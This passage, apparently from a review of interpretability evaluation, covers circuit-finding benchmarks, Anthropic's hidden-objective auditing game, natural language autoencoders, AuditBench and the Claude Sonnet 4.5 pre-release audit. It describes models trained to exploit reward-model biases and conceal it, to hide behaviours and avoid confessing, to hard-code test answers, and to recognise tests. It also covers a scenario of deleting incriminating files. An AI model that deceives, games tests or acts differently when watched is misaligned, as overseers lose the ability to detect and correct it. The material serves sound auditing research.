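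In the first of two tracks, a method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance to a task. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1 per cent, the top 0.2 per cent and so on up to the whole model, and replaces everything else with activations from a different input. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than keeping nothing and 1 if its logit difference equals the full model's. Two scores summarise the results across circuit sizes:

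- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that help the model with the task.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, so it rewards behaving like the model, including where some components hold it back.

The best method overall was EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. On the harder science questions in Llama, it scored 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, one at a time, was not always better. On indirect objects, the exact method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have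 done worse because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples, and that the effects of removing single connections may poorly predict the effect of removing many together.

The model with a known circuit allows a more direct check. EAP-IG-inputs ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it 71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The best method reached 81 per cent. This is a single, artificial model, but a method can evidently find circuits that reproduce a behaviour well without reliably identifying the right connections.

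In the second track, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a 1 from the units to the tens. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If researchers have found where a model represents the carry, copying that part of its activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

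Distributed alignment search, which learns directions specifically to pass this test, did best. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. One test intervened on the position of the right answer to a science question in Gemma 2. Averaged over layers, the interventions had the expected effect 76 per cent of the time with distributed alignment search, 63 per cent with neurons and 54 per cent with sparse autoencoder features. The carry was harder to find. In Llama, the best method averaged 54 per cent and reached only 65 per cent at its best layer. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or Llama may not add in the way the researchers proposed.

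### Automated circuit finding in 2026

Wang's team needed many experiments to find one circuit, so researchers have worked on automating the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped in a competition on the benchmark. By July 2026, the software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) offered thirteen circuit-finding algorithms.

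*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method that topped the benchmark's official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of components. At each step, it picks a circuit size at random, replaces the activations of components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts the ranking so that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly.

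A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did. This can happen when circuits leave out components like the GPT-2 heads that lower the right name's score. Such a high score is a success only if the aim is to find what helps the model, rather than to explain what the model does. Arora and colleagues point out that logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, which are the least informative. On an alternative measure that rewards accurate small circuits, their method came first or close behind an older gradient method, depending on the kind of component.

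Backup heads create a different problem for automated methods. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (October 2026) showed that replacing the activations of GPT-2's name movers has an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. A method that relied on these numbers would rank the backups first. When the researchers also held various later components at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

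Their method, JuntaLearner, tests sets of attention heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. They judged it on faithfulness and two further measures. "Kill" is how much of the behaviour disappears when they disable the circuit, and "net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. The averages below cover five tasks in each of three models and give extra weight to small circuits:

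| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact test of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner barely beat the exact test of single heads, but on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 15 minutes instead of 97. Training it on sets of heads rather than single heads improved its results. Holding all the later components fixed, which had worked well for the name movers, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama.

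Some methods had negative net scores on certain tasks, meaning that disabling the supposed circuit harmed performance on other tasks more than on the one it was meant to explain. Those methods had probably found general-purpose heads that many behaviours depend on, an error that faithfulness can miss.

On the original benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that Matryoshka attribution scored higher on CPR but JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92. Random rankings had scored about 0.7 in the benchmark's first tests, though those circuits were made of connections rather than whole components. Matryoshka attribution is trained to find components that preserve a behaviour when everything else changes, while JuntaLearner is trained to find components whose removal stops it. If a model has backup components, the two sets can differ, and someone who wants to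 switch off a behaviour needs the set JuntaLearner is trained to find.

Both methods rank components, but none of these scores measures whether anyone knows what the components do. For the indirect-object circuit, researchers learned what the heads do from experiments on each class of head, and that knowledge led them to the sentences that confused the model.

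## The 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective

Researchers who propose a circuit usually have no known correct answer to check it against. An auditing game provides one, because its organisers trained a defect into the model. An interpretability tool succeeds if it helps the auditors find that defect, even if they can't explain how the model computes anything. Finding out what is wrong with a model is one of the main things AI developers want from interpretability.

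### One motive behind dozens of habits

The game has three steps:

1. A red team trains a defect into a model and records what it did.
2. A blue team receives the model and a set of tools, and investigates without knowing what the defect is.
3. The blue team reports its conclusion, and examiners compare this with the red team's record.

If several blue teams of equal skill receive different tools, their results also show how much each tool contributes.

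Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its defect was a hidden objective to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. Reward models are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. They make mistakes, and a chatbot can exploit those mistakes to raise its scores.

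*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the red team created this motive. The team first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. According to these documents, the paper listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

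To win, the auditor must discover that the model is exploiting what it knows about errors in reward models. Noticing a symptom of this, such as chocolate in every recipe, is not enough.

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that several blue teams had worked out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model, and that some had used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but a few human teams can't show how much the tools helped, because teams differ in skill and can't replay the same game once they know the answer.

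### Finding the answer and recognising it

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported a rerun of the game with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own next steps. Agents can play repeatedly from the same starting point. The investigator agent could chat with a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

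A single agent found the hidden motive in 13 per cent of investigations under conditions Anthropic considered realistic. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, the combining agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each investigation has an independent 13 per cent chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of *n* investigations finds it is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 75 per cent for ten investigations. The combining agent therefore probably had the right answer among its ten reports much more often than it won. A judge that always recognised the right answer would have won 43 per cent of the time with only four reports.

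Recognising the answer is hard because correct reports are rare. Ten reports contain 1.3 correct ones on average, and in about half of the cases where any report is correct, only one is, so the combining agent has to prefer it to nine others. An agent that accepted the answer only when at least two reports gave it would win about 38 per cent of the time. This is close to the combining agent's actual win rate, though the agent may not have worked that way. It may also have won some games through its own further investigation, in which case it recognised the answer even less often than these figures suggest.

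In a real audit, nobody has the red team's record to check the reports against. Running more agents makes it more likely that one of them will be right, but the auditors still need a way to tell which one.

The tools that mattered most in the rerun were interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. Boyer's notes suggest that an agent needed at least one of the two to win. However, the two may have provided much the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when it had been trained on the target's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed when it had been trained without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as another way to search for the incriminating text.

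*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also warns that Anthropic used the game both to develop and to test its agents. The team took steps to avoid tailoring the agents to this one target, but the success rates may still be higher than on a new one. The agents also had problems that people would not have, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help human auditors equally.

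### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to let an auditor read activations directly, without searching the training data. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and has to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average value of

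‖*h* − reconstructor(verbalizer(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes explanations, and training makes those that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely. For example, if "a sentence about France that needs the name of its capital" leads to a more accurate reconstruction than "a sentence about geography", the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first.

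The reconstructions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the explanations readable, but their style and some of their assumptions come from another model's guesses.

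A readable explanation could contain a hidden code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the "grab it" couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Haiku, and the explanation of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions of the explanation and steered the model with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Because the edited explanation contained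 the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had been asked for an odd number, but a system prompt offered a reward for even ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name any number.

### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements. One explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during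 training, even as reconstruction improved.

An auditor can check an explanation's claims about the text by reading the text, but has no similar way to check its claims about the model's reasoning, which the auditor most wants to know about. Accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence that a claim is true. On average, deleting true claims from an explanation damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

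A good reconstruction may show only that the text identifies an activation, not that it describes what the activation contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a closely related method. The method's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better, and Chalnev concluded that the result mostly showed that the cycle of describing and rebuilding activations worked.

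Experiments on models trained to conceal a secret word suggest that the verbalizer does more than infer and rewrite the text the model has been reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve such models, produced by training each of four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the base models. Their explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, and the word changed with the model even when the text was the same. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most of its test models by verbalizing the difference between the altered and original models' activations.

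*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested information the model had not been trained to hide. The small model Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when given the essay itself. The activations may contain information that the model does not use when asked directly. The verbalizer may also have drawn some of the conclusions itself, since it is a full language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this possibility the most worrying, because an explanation could then describe reasoning that never took place in the target model.

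### Playing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried NLAs in the auditing game. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original paper. They gave it different combinations of tools, including conversation, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. Both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder were trained on general text without the invented documents.

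In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and read the NLA's explanations of activations from the response. Some explanations described the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

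The NLA helped auditors explain the habits they had found, but it did not significantly increase the number they found. The 12 to 15 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 13 per cent from 2025, because the auditor and its software were different and the earlier agents could use information from the training data.

The test relied on some outside information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar defect would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs. This would take a lot of compute, because each NLA requires reinforcement learning on two language models.

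The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents. "Without access to the training data" therefore means only that the auditor could not search that data and that the NLA's own training did not include it. Starting from a copy is legitimate, because a company auditing its own model could do the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the grading rubric crediting evidence from the model's internals, because the rubric for the 2025 rerun had given too little credit to reports that used such evidence to establish the motive. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, then left it unchanged for all the runs. The new clause is reasonable, since an auditor who reads the motive from activations has found it just as surely as one who finds the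 Oxford documents, but it makes the win rate depend partly on what graders accept as proof.

### What a win is evidence for

A win shows that an auditor found the defect with the tools and information available, but not which of these was responsible. Auditors who could search only the text containing the Oxford documents did very well without any interpretability tool. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and adding an NLA did not help. When they could also search the data from later training, they won less often, because they assumed that the defect came from that data and searched there instead. Here, the NLA improved their results.

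The comparison without training data is therefore the best evidence here that reading activations can reveal a hidden motive. This case also matters more in practice because, as Anthropic points out, the training data responsible for a real defect may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible.

Even so, the invented documents made the defect easier to describe. They gave the model a ready-made concept of reward-model bias, and an auditor could win by finding that concept in an explanation. A motive that developed without such documents might have no convenient name in the model's training text. This game doesn't test whether an NLA could still describe such a motive.

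The auditors were also told to look for the root cause of the model's misalignment, an advantage that a real auditor lacks. They never had to decide whether the model was misaligned at all, so the game does not measure how often they would accuse a harmless model. In January 2026, Anthropic described a game designed to test this. A human auditor and an automated agent examined five models and had to predict which three had been trained to sabotage their users' work and which two were benign. That design exposes false alarms, but it is easier in another respect, because the three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

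The success rates are also too low for a failed investigation to be reassuring. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a defect like the one in the game, and has a 15 per cent chance of finding such a defect. If the investigation finds nothing, the probability of a defect falls only to 46 per cent. With the pooled agents' 42 per cent success rate, it would fall to 37 per cent. Both figures assume that auditors never raise a false alarm.

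Repeated runs measure only how often a particular auditor finds this one defect. An NLA that helps with a motive involving reward models may not help with a model that sabotages code, so estimating a tool's general value requires games with many implanted behaviours.

Winning the game with an NLA is also weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability than for reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as a black box. An auditor can use its explanations to discover a motive without learning which of the model's components produce the motive or how they work together.

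## AuditBench and its 56 models with implanted behaviours

The game with the invented Oxford documents had only one target model, so a tool could do well there because of a quirk in how the red team trained it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have known hidden behaviours, then had the same automated investigator examine each one with different tools. They also released the models, the investigator and the scoring software, so anyone with a new tool can run the same comparison.

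### Implanting a behaviour and hiding it

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as being sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

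Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model trained on these documents shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

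Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed to their hidden behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. A model that hides its misalignment competently would not confess, so the researchers added a second stage of training. An automated red team questioned a version of Claude instructed to play PRISM-4 with the hidden behaviour. When Claude confessed, another language model rewrote its replies to remove the confessions. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the rewritten replies in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also trains it away from the original confessions, and it cut the confession rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession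 give 56 models.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It can always converse with its target and set the target's instructions, and in most conditions it has one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model compares these with the true behaviour, and the investigation succeeds if any of the ten captures it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 investigations per set.

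The black-box tools change how the agent gets text out of the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the conversational format and has the target continue raw text. Each of these tools has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results.

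The white-box tools include steering, which pushes the target towards honesty or towards the kind of reply that follows a confession-seeking prefill. Another tool uses a sparse autoencoder to list the features most active while the target processes 50 fixed questions, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" The logit lens takes activations from a layer partway through the model and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into predictions, which gives a rough idea of the model's prediction at that point.

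The last white-box tool is the activation oracle, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It resembles the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder, but a researcher can choose the question. Sheshadri and colleagues asked an oracle the same question five times about the activations at every token of the 50 fixed questions.

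| Tool added to conversation | Effect on the agent's success |
|---|---|
| None | About 37% on average |
| Prefilling | No improvement |
| User sampling | Modest improvement |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing agent | Similar on average, but with different behaviours found |
| Scaffolded user sampling or scaffolded text completion | Over 50% on average |
| Activation oracle | Better on 8 of 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models |
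| Steering based on prefills | Better on 6 of 14 behaviours in the same group |
| Sparse autoencoder, logit lens or honesty steering | Better on some behaviours and worse on others |

The models trained on documents and then with SFT were the easiest to audit, but even on these, the scaffolded black-box tools beat the white-box ones. The hardest were the models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, where the agent often did worse with an extra tool than with conversation alone.

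The 37 per cent average combines behaviours the agent nearly always finds with others it almost never finds. If every investigation had an independent 37 per cent chance of success, at least one of 16 would succeed on practically every model. But when the agent could only converse with the document-trained, SFT version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, it failed all 16 times. Repeating an investigation can't help much when the agent never sees the behaviour.

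### Anti AI Regulation and Contextual Optimism

That model, whose behaviour Sheshadri and colleagues call Anti AI Regulation, is the best case for white-box tools. With an activation oracle, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 investigations (88 per cent), compared with none using conversation alone, a difference far too large to be luck. The result is a weaker argument for looking inside the model, because scaffolded user sampling, which doesn't do so, succeeded all 16 times.

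The sparse autoencoder also helped, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. It listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the target showed its bias. But the agent found the right answer in only three of 16 investigations with the autoencoder, compared with none of 16 without it. If the autoencoder made no difference and three of the 32 investigations were bound to succeed, there would be about a one in nine chance that all three were ones that used it. The features may plausibly have guided the agent this way, but the count is weak evidence that they raised its success rate.

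This model was also one of 12 that the researchers set aside for developing their tools, which included choosing settings such as how strongly to steer and which autoencoder features to filter out. The tools' results on these 12 models, including the 88 per cent, may therefore be somewhat better than they would be on other models.

White-box tools did not help at all with Contextual Optimism, the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Using scaffolded user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of the document-trained version and all 16 of the transcript-trained one. When the target had to write messages as a user, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

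The transcript-trained version had learned this even though its training adjusted only how it produced the assistant's replies, not the user's messages. Training on the replies had evidently also taught it who the user usually was.

### Why good evidence may not help an agent

Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with cheaper tests that leave out the investigation. In one test, a language model reads a tool's output and makes ten guesses at the behaviour. In another, a judge who already knows the behaviour decides whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

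One is that agents use good tools poorly. They typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, even when told to use it often. When they could write the beginning of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have said anyway, which defeats the purpose. Scaffolding works partly because it takes these decisions away from the agent.

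A tool can also distract the agent. Targets steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misalignment, and the agent spent its time following up these confessions. Agents with Petri's transcripts reliably found the behaviours that appeared in them, including those that develop over several turns, but missed others that an agent with no extra tool would have found. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about opportunities for sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve.

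The last cause is that agents have difficulty getting from evidence to a hypothesis. One model, when asked to write code, tends to hard-code the answers to the test cases instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the specific situation that would have exposed the cheating. A judge who knows about the cheating can see at once that this feature is relevant, but an agent that doesn't know has no particular reason to pick it from a long list of features.

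A tool can therefore pass a test on its own and still fail when auditors use it. Several of the criteria in earlier sections have this limitation because they assess a tool or explanation by itself, for example by whether a feature label is accurate or a circuit is faithful. If the aim is better audits, researchers need to test whether auditors reach the right conclusion more often with the tool than without it.

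A poor result with an agent is harder to interpret. The tool may have contained no useful information, or Haiku 4.5 may have failed to use it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The tests without an agent help to tell these two causes apart. A later project, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, applied both tests to natural language autoencoders. It had too many explanations to include one for every token, so it selected tokens by how accurately the autoencoder had reconstructed their activations. A tool that does well on such tests would still need to be tried with an agent.

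### How fair the comparison is

In the online discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader saw the results as a significant setback for using interpretability in audits. The training against confession had targeted prompts and prefills, which are black-box attacks, so it should have weakened black-box tools most and given white-box tools an advantage. But the white-box tools mostly did not outperform the black-box ones. The reader had thought such a poor result quite unlikely.

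Another reader largely agreed but thought the result counted mainly against existing white-box methods. Researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible, and quite different methods might work much better. This reader accepted that the result was also some evidence against trying more methods of the same general kind.

A further reason for caution is that the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle each returned a fixed set of results on the same 50 questions, most of which ask about secrets or hidden goals in general terms. If the agent began to suspect a bias about regulation, it could not ask the oracle about regulation or look at the target's activations during a conversation on the subject. By contrast, the agent could give the helper model behind the scaffolded tools a hint about what to explore. The benchmark shows that these versions of the white-box tools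 were less useful than scaffolded prompting, but an oracle that can answer follow-up questions might do better.

The scaffolded tools also gave the agent far more material. A single use could return 100 responses from the target, whereas an ordinary message returned one, and tool output did not count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. Some of the tools' advantage over plain conversation must come from this extra material. The comparison is still useful to an auditor who just wants the best available tool, but it does not show which kind of access is more informative for the same amount of computing.

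### What a success rate means here

A reader asked why conversation alone did so well against models trained not to confess. Another reader, who had spoken to the researchers, said one reason was that allowing ten guesses makes success easier. The training against confession had also failed completely for some behaviours, which raised the average.

The agent's instructions encourage it to use most of its ten guesses and to include those it is less sure about, so a successful investigation may contain nine false accusations. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten. The 2025 rerun of the auditing game suggested that recognising a correct report among several wrong ones is difficult, and AuditBench does not test this. It also does not test whether an agent would accuse a harmless model, because every target has an implanted behaviour and the agent is told this.

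The number of investigations also makes the averages look more precise than they are. If all 896 investigations were independent, a success rate of 37 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But the 16 investigations of each model mostly repeat the same test. If the agent either always or never solved a given model, there would in effect be 56 results, and the standard error would be about 6.5 points. The 56 models also share 14 behaviours, and if the behaviour alone decided the outcome, the standard error would be about 13 points. The true standard error is probably between 1.6 and 13 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than this suggests, because every tool is tested on the same models, but 14 behaviours are still a small sample of what could go wrong with an AI system.

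The known answer is not quite complete either, because training can produce behaviours that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for such side effects and found that in about a fifth of them the target finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Nearly all the affected models had KTO training, and the researchers traced the fault to that training data, where about 11 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the paper's experiments. In one of the worst-affected models, the share of affected responses on a targeted test fell from 66.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

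Spot checks of three retrained models still revealed occasional oddities, such as invented facts about PRISM-4's size and sudden changes of subject. Llama also had some odd behaviours before this training, which the researchers did not remove. An agent that reports one of these behaviours gets no credit, even though the behaviour may be real.

### Whether implanted behaviours resemble natural ones

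AuditBench can help companies choose tools for real audits only if its models resemble ones that go wrong without anyone intending it. Implanted behaviours probably leave unusual traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. In some models trained on synthetic documents, simple interpretability techniques could reveal what the documents were about.

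Sheshadri and colleagues' fine-tuning method may add to this. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and implanted each behaviour by training a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. The adapter can change each weight matrix it applies to along at most 64 directions, out of thousands. They used a second adapter to train the models not to confess. Changes this restricted should be easier to detect than those made by the long and varied training of a commercial model.

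*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes advantage of these traces by comparing each altered model with a reference, such as the original model. Its white-box method subtracts the original weights from the altered ones and splits each difference into a sum of simple parts, ordered from the strongest (*σ*₁) to the weakest:

*W*(altered) − *W*(original) = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

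Each part has one input direction *v*, one output direction *u* and a strength *σ*. The method keeps only the first part, on the theory that the implanted behaviour is concentrated there. It did substantially better than the best earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models, but stayed close to the baseline on the transcript-trained models. Even within the benchmark, then, its success depends on how the researchers implanted the behaviour.

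The paper's black-box method compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. Suppose a revealing word has a probability of 0.1 per cent in the altered model and 0.001 per cent in the original. An auditor would rarely see it in ordinary output, but the hundredfold difference makes it stand out. This method performed as well as the white-box one. It also works when a model with a safety prompt replaces the original as the reference.

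An auditor of a commercial model could make the same kind of comparison, but the result would be much harder to interpret. The difference between a finished assistant and the model it started from includes everything the later training taught, such as answering questions politely and refusing dangerous requests. The strongest part of that difference might be unrelated to any defect. Comparing two successive versions of an assistant would narrow the search, but only for problems that first appeared in the newer version.

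The black-box tools may benefit from the traces too. Text completion worked especially well on models trained on raw documents, and user sampling exposed Contextual Optimism by reproducing the kind of user who appeared in its training conversations. A fault that arose from many small influences would have no distinctive set of documents or conversations for these tools to recover. The ranking of black-box tools above white-box tools might therefore change on natural faults, but AuditBench can't show how.

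Natural faults could also be easier to find in some ways. AuditBench's models were trained to deny what they do, whereas a developer whose model flatters its users has usually not trained it to hide this. A model with a consistent aim of its own might show signs of it in many situations. The first reader in the discussion still thought interpretability fairly likely to help with coherent misalignment of this kind, but knew of no strong evidence for it. Since nobody knows which training method produces the most realistic targets, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made with several methods. This would guard against choosing a tool that suits only one method, though all the models could be unrealistic in the same way.

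A separate evaluation by Anthropic gives another reason to doubt that success on fine-tuned models carries over to other work. It used three interpretability tools, chosen because each had helped in earlier auditing games on such models. Language models had to predict whether changing the circumstances would alter a target model's behaviour. Some saw only a transcript, while others could also use one of the tools up to five times on the target's activations.

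None of the tools beat the transcript alone. This was true for two targets and three families of predictor, and it still held when Anthropic tried to get the predictors to use the tools better. But predicting the effect of a known change is a different task from discovering an unknown behaviour, so the result does not show how much the tools' earlier success depended on the traces that fine-tuning leaves.

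## Interpretability in pre-release audits of Claude

Unlike an auditing game, an audit of a new model before release has no known answer. An interpretability tool can still meet a practical criterion if evidence from inside the model changes the audit's conclusions. But how much confidence each finding deserves depends on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

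Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after what it believes was the first audit to examine a leading language model's internals before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical report published with the model, describes a test with 100 invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave. In one of them, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan could soon expose its own misconduct, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the situations, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent.

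However, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked over 80 per cent of the time that the situation looked like a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Models rarely misbehave after making such a remark, so a perfect score might be weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use. Auditors could discard responses that mention a test, but this would not be enough if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, could not rule out that evaluation awareness had contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

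Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They then compared the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and "rationalism and AI safety" were among those that strengthened most on tests of misbehaviour. In the 100 invented situations, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

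These features mostly confirmed what the remarks had suggested. The researchers learned more by suppressing the model's awareness to see whether its behaviour changed. They chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including the four above. The other four were differences between the activations on contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token.

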